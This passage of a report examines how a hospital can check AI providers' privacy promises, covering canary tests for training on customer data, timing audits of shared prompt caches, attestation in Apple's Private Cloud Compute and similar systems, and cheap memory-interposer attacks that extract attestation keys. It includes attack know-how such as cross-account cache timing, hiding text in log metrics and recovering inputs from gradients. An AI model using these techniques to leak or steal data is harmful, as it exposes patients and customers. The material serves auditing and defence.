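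Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random canaries, which are unique strings placed in data so that their later appearance reveals that someone used the data. The hospital draws one string at random from a set of *N* candidates, sends only that one, and later ranks all *N* by the probability the new model gives them. If the provider did not train on the string, the model cannot depend on the draw, so the chance that the sent string ranks among the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 candidates, the sent string would reach the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. The hospital doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, but it does have to draw the string fairly and make sure that nobody has a reason to copy it elsewhere.

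They accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which researchers have detected when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. One hospital's notes would be a far smaller share. The other is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long and unusual passage from a short prompt. The newspapers suing OpenAI rely on this kind of evidence. Extraction is very persuasive when it works, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a text was not used in training. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, and the researchers could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability.

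### Twenty pairs of random strings

In a simple version of the canary test, the hospital generates 20 pairs of random strings, perhaps disguised as the serial numbers of fictional implants. It tosses a coin to choose one string from each pair, puts that string into an invented discharge note, and sends the note to the service. It keeps the other string secret. The hospital also gives a lawyer a sealed list of the pairs and coin tosses, so that nobody can later accuse it of picking the strings that happened to score well.

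When the provider releases a new model, the hospital checks which string in each pair the model finds likelier. If the provider did not train on the notes, each sent string wins with probability 1/2. The chance of 16 or more wins is then

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006.

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins. A provider would find it hard to dismiss such a result as luck, but there might be another explanation. The strings could have reached the training data because an administrator had agreed to share the hospital's data, a tester had clicked a feedback button, or another company's software had handled the request. The hospital should check for all of these before it sends anything.

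Sixteen wins out of 20 is a strong effect. Suppose instead that the provider trains on one conversation in ten, and that the model always prefers the strings it has seen. A sent string then wins 55% of the time (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%). For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of pairs has to be about

((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 616.

The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, roughly with the inverse square of the distance from 50%.

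| Chance that the sent string wins | When this could happen | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | One exposure, scored against a twin model that never saw the text | 13 |
| 55% | Training on one string in ten, with a perfect preference for those | About 600 |
| 51.9% | One exposure, with no reference model | About 4,300 |
| 50.5% | Training on one string in a hundred, with a perfect preference for those | About 62,000 |

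Banaei and colleagues measured the 85% and 51.9% on real documents, so random strings may behave differently. The gap between these two rows shows how much a reference model matters. No customer has a twin of a commercial model, but a hospital can score all its strings on the provider's current model before sending any, then subtract those scores from a later model's scores. This resembles the test that needed 87 pairs, but it would probably need more, because two generations of a commercial model differ much more than two training stages of the same model.

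A hospital that repeats the test on every release also has to allow for false alarms. Ten tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one.

### How much repetition it takes

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted strings in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of text. They called the strings copyright traps, after the fictitious streets that mapmakers draw to catch copyists. They inserted each trap into one book between one and 1,000 times and trained the model on each book twice. The table gives the AUC of their best test, which used a reference model, for the longer traps.

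| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result, an AUC of 0.75, required about 2,000 exposures to a 100-token passage. At that length and repetition, the AUC varied with how predictable the text was, from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least predictable.

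Later work mostly agrees that rare text leaves only a weak trace in a model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that ordinary tests of this kind found no meaningful signal when a text appeared only a few times in the training data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, notes that when a model seems to have memorised something after one exposure, it is often a template or common pattern that the model could reconstruct.

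Banaei and colleagues got much better results with less repetition. With a 1% false-alarm rate, their test detected 6% of the scientific papers that the model was trained on once, 14% of those it was trained on twice, 41% at four exposures and 79% at eight. The figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. The papers were also much longer than Meeus's traps, and the test could compare the model with its twin. A hospital's own test would fall somewhere between the two experiments, probably nearer to the traps, because it has no twin model.

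Sending the same 100-token paragraph 1,000 times costs little, but the repetition changes what the test measures. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that adding more canaries to a fine-tuning dataset can sharply increase how much the model memorises, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about a single real record. A positive result would still prove that the provider trained on the strings, but not that anyone could recover a patient's note from the model.

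### Obstacles on a real service

Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which could reduce 1,000 copies of a canary to one. Meeus and colleagues point out that most developers remove only duplicate documents, so a passage repeated across different documents would remain. The hospital should therefore put its canary into many different invented notes. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies canaries that vary slightly from copy to copy, which a search for exact repeats would miss, but acknowledges that an informed developer could still remove them on purpose.

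Filters are another problem. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) warns that if canaries look different from the surrounding data, whoever holds the data can filter them out before training and defeat the audit. Meeus and colleagues found that common quality filters did not affect their traps. But a provider that trains on customer conversations may first strip out names and identifying numbers. That would remove a canary that looks like a patient's record number, while the rest of the note would still be used for training. An odd but harmless sentence about the weather would be a safer canary because it is more likely to remain.

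Where the canary appears in the conversation can also matter. In fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the reply, masking the user's message so that it serves only as context. *Unmasking the Secret Code* found that masking greatly affected measured memorisation. A careful tester would therefore ask the service to repeat the canary in its summary, so that it appears in both the user's message and the reply.

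The test also needs a way to measure which string the model is more likely to produce. All 18 tests in the study by Shi and colleagues assume access to statistics such as token probabilities, which many hosted services don't return for text that the customer supplies. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead estimates them by prompting the model. A hospital could also show the model both strings in random order and ask it to continue the note with one of them. Because a coin toss decided which string to send, even a crude method like this keeps the false-positive rate correct, but it needs more pairs, possibly far more.

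Finally, the hospital may have to wait a long time. Text sent in January might enter a model released the following winter. It might also enter a model that the provider uses only internally, such as a misuse classifier, which customers cannot query. The trace that the text leaves can also fade while the developer continues training. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by its end. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect.

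### Timing a shared cache

Caches are easier to test because the evidence arrives within seconds. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical audit based on how quickly cached answers return and ran it on 17 providers in September and October 2024, as described in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

The test used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, once or several times, so that the server might cache it. The attacker then sent a prompt that began with the victim's first 4,750 letters but ended differently, and measured the time until the first token of the reply. For comparison, the attacker also timed new strings of random letters, which could not be in any cache. If the provider shares no cache between the two accounts, both sets of times come from the same distribution.

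The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To make a false accusation very unlikely, they reported caching only if the probability of a gap at least that large without caching was below one in 100 million. A test on a chat model cost less than $10.

The auditors tested for caching within a single account, then between two users in the same organisation where the service allowed it, and finally between users with no connection to each other. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching.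 A hospital might use one to index its notes. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the audit found sharing only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but could not make this work. One wrong token ruins every later guess, and the cache stores each guess, so a repeated guess may be fast only because of the first attempt. They thought an attack might be easier on a known form with a few private fields, which describes many discharge summaries.

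The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. Few audits or accreditations have produced such a direct result, and the testing needed no cooperation from the companies.

The same audit shows that a timing test can miss a cache. The researchers knew their prompts were hitting DeepSeek's cache because the service reported how many tokens of each prompt came from it, but they found no significant difference in response times. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so the undetected caching was not a breach in this case.

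### Retests and intermediaries

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, and added the providers' own counts of cached tokens where available. With direct connections, none of the three met the threshold for sharing between accounts. Groq's response times gave a p-value of 0.008, which might look suspicious in an ordinary study, but its cached-token counts showed no sharing.

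The result changed when both accounts went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers. OpenRouter uses its own credentials by default, so providers treat all OpenRouter customers as one organisation. In this setup, Fahey found cache sharing between unrelated OpenRouter customers at all three providers. On Groq, every test prompt for which the service reported a count hit the other customer's cache. On OpenAI, 4.8% did. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked for access to the code, but did not reply after receiving access.

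A software firm that serves many hospitals through one account could create the same problem. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys, but they may not solve it. Fahey points out that, as of late 2025, a key only influenced which server handled a request, so two users with different keys could still be sent to the same server and share its cache.

Providers have an incentive to share caches between users because it saves money. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites measurements in which up to 30% of the reuse of prompt openings occurred between different users. It also finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the service is, so a test could miss sharing at a busy time and detect it at a quieter one.

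Providers can also keep a shared cache and hide the timing differences that reveal it. Gu and colleagues suggest delaying fast answers to match slow ones, which would still save the provider computing time. *Mirage* (2026) describes a subtler defence that leaves sensitive text in the shared cache and disguises response times only when someone appears to be probing. Either defence would protect a patient from a curious stranger, but an auditor who timed the service would also find nothing and might wrongly conclude that each customer had a separate cache. Counts of cached tokens avoid this problem, and *KeyPooling* (2026) uses them as its main evidence for sharing through gateways, but the auditor has to rely on the provider to report them.

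### What a clean result is worth

A positive result from either kind of test can disprove a provider's promise, but a clean canary test may mean little. Suppose again that a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its provider secretly trains on its notes. With 20 pairs, the hospital needs at least 15 wins for a positive result at the 5% level. If training would make the sent strings win 55% of the time, the test has about a 6% chance of detecting it, and a clean result lowers the hospital's estimate from 10% to 9.7%. With about 600 pairs, a clean result would lower it to 2.3%. Both figures assume that the filters did not remove the canaries and that the hospital tested the right model.

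Retention is even harder to test for, because these tests detect stored text only if it affects a later answer. A prompt in an abuse monitoring log, a crash dump or a backup changes neither the model's probabilities nor its speed. The provider could keep the prompt for ten years and let staff read it, and the customer would see no difference. If a cached prompt stops producing fast answers after an hour, the customer learns that the server no longer uses the cache entry, but the tensors may still be on a disk. Questioning DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, would not have revealed the logs that the company had left open to the internet.

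## Hardware attestation and published code

Outside tests cannot detect a stored prompt that never affects an answer. But before sending a prompt, a customer can ask for evidence about the software that will handle it. Some chips can provide a signed statement of what software they are running. If that software cannot store the prompt or send it elsewhere, the customer no longer has to rely only on the provider's word. Apple launched a service of this kind in 2024 and has since published much of its software.

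### How a machine proves what it runs

On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines) can read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. Usually, the processor encrypts all of a virtual machine's memory with keys that the processor itself manages, so an engineer who copies the memory from outside gets only ciphertext. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV.

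Language models run mostly on GPUs, which also need protection, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open system for private inference, explains that the processor and the GPU first set up an encrypted session. The patient's note then stays encrypted as it travels between them.

Remote attestation lets a customer check from a distance what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement, which changes if even one character of the software changes. A chip in the machine signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

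The statement also has to be fresh, since one from last month might describe a machine that has changed, so the verifier adds a new random number, called a nonce. The statement must also cover the public key the customer will use to encrypt the note. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine statement with their own key. In *OpenPcc*, the signed report contains a hash of the nonce and the machine's public key. The customer's software recomputes this hash and sends nothing if the two values differ.

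The hospital still has to know which measurement to expect. If the provider told each customer directly, it could give the hospital the measurement of a special version that records its data. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of the software versions that may run in the service. If the hospital's software accepts only versions in the log, the provider cannot use a special version without listing it publicly. Such logs usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing an old entry changes that final hash, which exposes the change to anyone who saved the earlier value. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a version is listed.

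### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles the Apple Intelligence features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that even simple summaries go to PCC. If a doctor selects a discharge note on a Mac and asks for a summary, the Mac sends the request to PCC without notifying the doctor. No setting keeps all such work on the device.

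The Mac first needs a token that proves it may use the service without revealing whose Mac it is, which Apple provides using blind signatures. The Mac picks a random number *r* and sends Apple *m*·*r*ᵉ, where *m* is the token, *e* is part of Apple's public key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large number *N*. Apple signs by raising this to its private exponent *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ·*r*. The Mac divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the Mac later presents the token, Apple can check the signature but cannot connect the token to the account that requested it.

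A load balancer then offers the Mac a small set of servers, called nodes, that are likely to be free. The Mac checks each node's certificate and whether the node's measurement matches a release in the public log. It encrypts the request and gives the decryption key only to the nodes that pass, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes. Unlike the gateway in front of OpenAI's API, PCC's gateways cannot read the note, so a careless engineer cannot make them log its contents.

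The request travels through another company's relay. That company can see the Mac's network address but cannot read the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. This separation fails if the two companies share their records. It also doesn't remove names from the note, and a discharge summary usually identifies the patient in its first line.

One of the approved nodes decrypts the note, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Apple added a second protection in case the deletion fails. At each restart, the node's security processor creates new random keys for the data disk and never stores them, so nobody can read anything a faulty program wrote there before the restart. Until the node restarts, the protection depends on the software deleting the note properly.

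### The five requirements

Apple built PCC to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | What it demands | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Use the data only to answer the request, then keep nothing | Deletion after the reply, recycled memory, new disk keys at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits instead of policies, with no reliance on outside components | Encryption directly to the nodes; only code that Apple has signed can run |
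| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | No remote shell or debugging tools; a filter on logs |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one user without attacking the whole system | Blind signatures, the relay, and encryption to a few nodes at a time |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the promises against the software in production | The public log, published software images and research tools |

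The third requirement deals with careless engineers and rogue employees. On most cloud services, an engineer can log in to a running server through a remote shell, a program that accepts typed commands over a network. During an outage, the engineer might copy users' data while trying to back up the machine. PCC nodes have no remote shell, and staff cannot add one later because the nodes run only code that Apple has signed for them.

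PCC has no general-purpose logging either. Only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node, so an error report cannot simply include the failed request. How well this works depends on the fields Apple allows. A field for response time is harmless, but a free-text field for error messages could carry part of a note. A programmer could also encode text in numeric fields. Good compression reduces English to about one bit per character, so a note of 3,000 characters would fit into around 50 log entries with 64 spare bits each. The code to do this would have to be in the software Apple publishes, where a researcher might find it.

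Non-targetability protects an individual better than it protects a hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief secretly controls 5 of 10,000 nodes and that three nodes can decrypt each request. The thief would have about a 0.15% chance of being able to decrypt a particular note. A hospital that sends 1,000 notes a day would expose one or two daily, although the thief could not choose which.

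Apple's schedule for publishing software leaves a gap in the fifth requirement. The company promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. But devices accept a release as soon as it is logged, so a node could process notes for weeks with software that no outsider has read. Apple could not quietly replace that software with a cleaner version afterwards, because the log already holds the original's measurement.

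### What outsiders have been able to inspect

Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the design within days of Apple's announcement in June 2024, working only from Apple's description because Apple had not yet released any code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* praised the design's conventional security but raised several doubts. Apple in effect owned the attestation keys, which limited what an attestation could prove to anyone who distrusted Apple. Outsiders could not judge the log filter without knowing which fields it let through. Trail of Bits also asked whether Apple would ever train models on PCC, because a trained model retains some of its training data and the service could no longer claim to leave no trace.

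In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide, rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, and a Virtual Research Environment that runs the node software, with minor changes, on a researcher's own Mac. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the log filter and the code that creates and checks attestations. Researchers can now read the filter's code and send test requests through a copy of the node. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one researcher used the environment to find a flaw that let an attacker redirect a node's logs.

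Outsiders cannot use the published source code to confirm what PCC's nodes run. PCC lacks reproducible builds, so they cannot compile the source into a program with exactly the measurement in the log. Researchers have to work from the compiled programs, from which Apple removes the names that would make them easier to follow.

Dittmar and colleagues found cases where the live service differed from Apple's source code or documentation. The source code includes a signature check for one of the device's tokens, but the service accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. They could reuse some "one-time" tokens two to five times. They also swapped tokens between two Macs, and the service kept working even though Apple's documentation describes a check that should have prevented this.

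These faults concern who may use the service and how often. The researchers found no sign that nodes stored prompts, and the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. But the missing signature check is a reason not to treat source code as a complete account of a running service. Settings also matter, and the security guide's current table of contents, copied by ConductAtlas, lists programs whose configuration can change while a node is running.

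### Approved software can still keep data

The hospital's software accepts a program if the hardware has signed the program's measurement and that measurement is in the log. Even if every signature is valid and the log is perfect, the measurement doesn't show whether the program keeps a record of the data it processes, so someone has to read the program to find out.

Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small demonstration of this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They studied Apple Reference Image, a system that sends a camera's raw image data to PCC so that PCC can certify a photograph as genuine. They simulated the attestation and the log on their own computers and did not test Apple's servers. They wrote two programs that resized photographs, one that kept nothing and one that secretly used each photograph for one step of training, and put both programs' measurements in the log.

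Both programs passed every check on 27 photographs and returned identical files. When the researchers removed the second program's measurement from the log, the client rejected that program, so the checks were working. The second program was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower in the typical case.

It did not keep the photographs themselves. It kept a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a training program how to adjust a model. For one neuron in the first layer of a simple network, with a single input *x*, the gradient of the weights is the gradient of the bias multiplied by *x*:

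∇W = (∇b) · x, so x = ∇W / ∇b.

Dividing one stored quantity by the other therefore recovers the input. The researchers rebuilt every 64-by-64-pixel image with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. Each gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, the same as an image of that size with three colours and four bytes per value. A provider could truthfully say it had deleted the photograph while holding a small copy in another form. The recovery is exact only under narrow conditions, including a network of this type and a gradient from a single image.

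The demonstration leaves out inspection, the step on which Apple relies most. Nobody inspected the second program before it entered the log, and a researcher who read it would probably have noticed the training step. On PCC, researchers can look for such code in the published software. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Apple's service keeps data, but it shows how much depends on someone actually reading the code.

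The amount of published material to review is growing. The July 2026 version of the security guide, as ConductAtlas recorded it, describes an agent that holds conversations and uses tools, with "bounded cross-request state", so some information can persist from one request to the next. In *IQ Check*, on a forum for administrators of Apple devices, boberito (2025) quoted an earlier version of the documentation that allowed for a future cache of user data, encrypted with a key from the user's device. The node would erase its own copy of the key after each request and could read the data again only when the device sent the key back. This is a sound way to store a conversation, but a hospital that needs to know where all its data is stored would have to include the encrypted copy.

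### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Until 2026 Apple ran PCC only on its own chips in its own data centres. On 8 June that year it announced that it would also run new workloads, including complex reasoning and tool use, on Google Cloud. These workloads rely on models that Apple built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. The machines use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip.

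Apple now had to protect data from the company that owned the building. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware key at the start of a chain of signatures. If an attacker had a 1% chance of breaking each root, and the two were independent, the chance of breaking both would be one in 10,000. The real benefit is probably smaller because servers in one building share some risks.

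This partly addresses Trail of Bits' complaint about the keys, because Apple no longer supplies all the hardware used to attest its service. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust. Husain and Nguyen add that each new vendor brings firmware and a supply chain that users also have to trust.

Apple regards the encrypted memory of a trusted execution environment as only one part of the design. On Google Cloud, it also wants outsiders to be able to check the host software that runs outside the protected virtual machine. Google and Apple built an open-source version of that software for this purpose, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). The decryption keys are kept in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads users' requests would not immediately expose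 the keys.

Apple said that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Its announcement did not list which protections were missing at the start, so preview users could not tell exactly which ones they had.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the protections work, Google holds only encrypted data and cannot load software that Apple has not approved, so it would have little to hand over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on such systems, goes further, arguing that nobody can compel the provider to produce users' queries.

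That is true of notes that no longer exist, but a court could try to make Apple release a version of PCC that stores requests, much as the 2025 order made OpenAI keep deleted chats. Apple could not comply in complete secrecy, because devices would reject the new version until its measurement was in the public log, and researchers would expect to see the software within 90 days. A hospital using an ordinary API would not get this kind of warning.

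### How other systems compare

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips inside protected areas called Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Users' devices connect to these enclaves through remote attestation and encryption, according to eWeek's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI*. Meta's Private Processing, also from 2025, lets people use Meta's AI on their WhatsApp messages in a similar way. It runs a second model inside a TEE to check summaries against Meta's standards, so staff do not need to see the messages for this check.

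In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a design that would keep prompts encrypted until they reach a protected environment and would guard the model's weights in a similar way. A company that wants to stop spies from stealing its models therefore has its own reason to build such a system.

*OpenPcc* graded the Apple, Google and Anthropic systems on the evidence available to the public, along with its own.

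| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic's design | *OpenPcc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deleted after each request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Outsiders can rebuild the software | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| User stays anonymous | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operator separate from the hardware's root of trust | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these grades conflict with the paper's text, where Google is criticised for controlling both the service and the root of trust, and Anthropic's design is credited with remote attestation. Apple's poor grade in the last row fits the servers Apple builds itself but not the newer ones at Google. The second row is the most useful for a hospital. Google had published no software for outsiders to inspect, so a valid attestation from its service would identify a program that only Google could read.

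*OpenPcc* runs on hardware that anyone can buy or rent. A service from Intel checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU and signs one statement that covers both, so the company running the model does not vouch for itself. But the prototype's client accepts a machine that Intel reports as "OutOfDate", which usually means it lacks security updates. A hospital should refuse such a machine. The design also relies on the hardware makers to deal with side channels, which are leaks through timing and other indirect signs.

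*Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents a separate project with almost the same name, which consists of a standard and free software from the company Confident Security. The project also tries to hide what payment records and the timing of requests could reveal about a user.

### What the protection costs

The *OpenPcc* paper measured its system on one H100 GPU running Llama-3 8B, a small open model. The full attestation took about two seconds once the system was warm. A client can reuse the result for several minutes, which spreads that time over many requests. If *n* requests share one attestation, it adds an average of about 2,032/*n* + 1.5 milliseconds to each, or 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and under 4 for 1,000.

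Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the protection delayed the first token of the reply by a median of 6.7%, compared with the same service without it. The worst case was 28.9%, for a very short prompt sent alone. For the largest workloads, the delay fell below 1% because the model's computation took up nearly all the time. After the first token, the service typically generated text 3.8% more slowly.

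Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. The paper cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 128-token summary would take more than ten minutes, compared with about a second and a half at the 88 tokens a second that *OpenPcc* reached. The two systems run different models, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why companies have chosen trusted execution environments.

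These figures may not carry over to frontier models, which run across many GPUs that must exchange data securely. *OpenPcc* also erases the KV cache after every request. A provider that did the same would lose the savings from prompt caching. For an application that sends the same long instructions with every note, losing those savings could cost more than the encryption.

### Which models customers can reach this way

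PCC offers Apple's own models. In tests between December 2025 and March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues found them clearly weaker than the leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was ahead by 16.7% to 22.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The later models that Apple built with Google are presumably better.

PCC was also hard to use for anything Apple had not planned. The researchers had to switch off security features on a Mac to send their own prompts, and each device credential allowed only about 1,000 requests a day. Apple has since opened the service to app developers. They need no API key and pay nothing per token, and each request counts against the user's iCloud account, according to Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*. A hospital could now build a summarising app for its doctors' iPhones, but it still could not easily connect PCC to a records system that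 processes notes overnight with no user present.

None of the working systems described here offers GPT or Claude. Apple's devices can pass some requests to ChatGPT, but those requests leave PCC, and boberito lists a separate setting that administrators can use to block them. The ZDR arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on contracts and account settings. InfoQ noted that Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock came with mandatory 30-day retention, which moved it further from Apple's approach. In late 2025, during its dispute with the newspapers, OpenAI added to its long-term roadmap encryption that would prevent even OpenAI from reading ChatGPT messages.

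| Route | What the customer can check | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's models on PCC | Attestation against a public log, plus published software | Apple devices and Apple's models |
| Gemini through Private AI Compute | Attestation, but no published software | Google's own features on users' devices |
| An open model on rented confidential machines | Attestation of software the customer chose | The customer has to run the service |
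| GPT or Claude under ZDR | Contract terms and account settings | No hardware evidence about the software |

An organisation with enough engineers can build the third route itself. Google Cloud rents out virtual machines with confidential GPUs and has released free software that keeps a prompt encrypted until it reaches the protected machine. The hospital could then run an open model and set the server to log nothing.

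Google may extend the same protection to its largest TPU systems. In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which pairs Google's chips with AMD processors to create a protected environment for inference and for training on private data. Google says the protection barely reduces speed. But TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* points out that important security details remain unpublished, and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

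### From no retention to no training

Attestation can also support a training exclusion. To train a model on a note, a provider has to get the text, a gradient or an altered copy of the model out of the node that processed it. If the node has no permanent storage and can send only the reply and a few approved metrics, none of these reaches the training team. Husain and Nguyen recommend restrictions like these for the photographs that Apple certifies.

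Checking the ways data can leave the system is also much easier than understanding everything inside it. No reviewer can read a model's billions of weights to find out how it would respond to every possible note. But a program that cannot write to a disk or open a network connection cannot save the note, whatever its weights are. The reviewer has to examine the log filter, the storage settings and any tools the model can call. Tools are the hardest to check, because a model that looks up a drug in an outside database has to send some of the note's contents to that database.

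This evidence covers only the machines that take part, so the same note can still reach a training set through a consumer chatbot or a feedback button. Other research therefore tries to prove which data a finished model was trained on.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods for "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The provider records the training run, including the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. It commits to this record with hashes so that any later change can be detected. An auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each with the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Another test needs less computation and uses the fact that models tend to fit text they have just seen unusually well. If the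 text declared for an interval shows no such effect at its end, the provider probably trained on something else.

The test that takes less computation is good at exposing data that the provider declared but did not use, but the hospital worries that the provider used its notes without declaring them. An auditor who repeats 20 of 1,000 intervals has a 2% chance of picking the one in which a provider hid a batch of notes. Even then, a few notes might change the model by less than the rounding differences between GPUs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed the rounding problem by having the trainer record how it rounded certain results, so that an auditor with a different GPU can reproduce the run exactly. An undeclared note in a repeated interval should then show up as a mismatch.

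This requires the auditor to see the training data, which providers guard closely and which may contain other customers' secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that, because they show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of a network with 10 million parameters this way, but each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for a great many steps.

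More simply, a trusted auditor with access to the committed data could search it for the hospital's canaries. If the provider had trained the model inside TEEs, the hardware could sign a record of the training data, and nobody would need to repeat the training. Either way, the proof would apply only to the model the provider submitted, not to an in-house misuse classifier.

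## Attacks on attested systems and independent reviews of them

Attestation depends on signing keys that are supposed to stay secret inside a processor. In 2025, researchers extracted some of these keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, so a cloud host could carry it out more easily than most outside attackers.

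### Cheap attacks on server memory

Researchers have attacked attested systems with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and the motherboard and expose the data passing between them. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for the Battering RAM attack, for less than €50 according to KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built another for the WireTap attack. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and neither relied on a software bug, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers.

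| Attack | Memory | Processors attacked | Equipment | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; a way around attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) | Up to $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel fifth-generation Xeon (SGX and TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; other signing keys on AMD |

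SGX, an older Intel technology than TDX, protects only part of a program. SEV-SNP is the current version of AMD's SEV. Earlier work put the cost of watching server memory this way at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used secondhand equipment and think a hobbyist could do the same. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a cloud host normally has.

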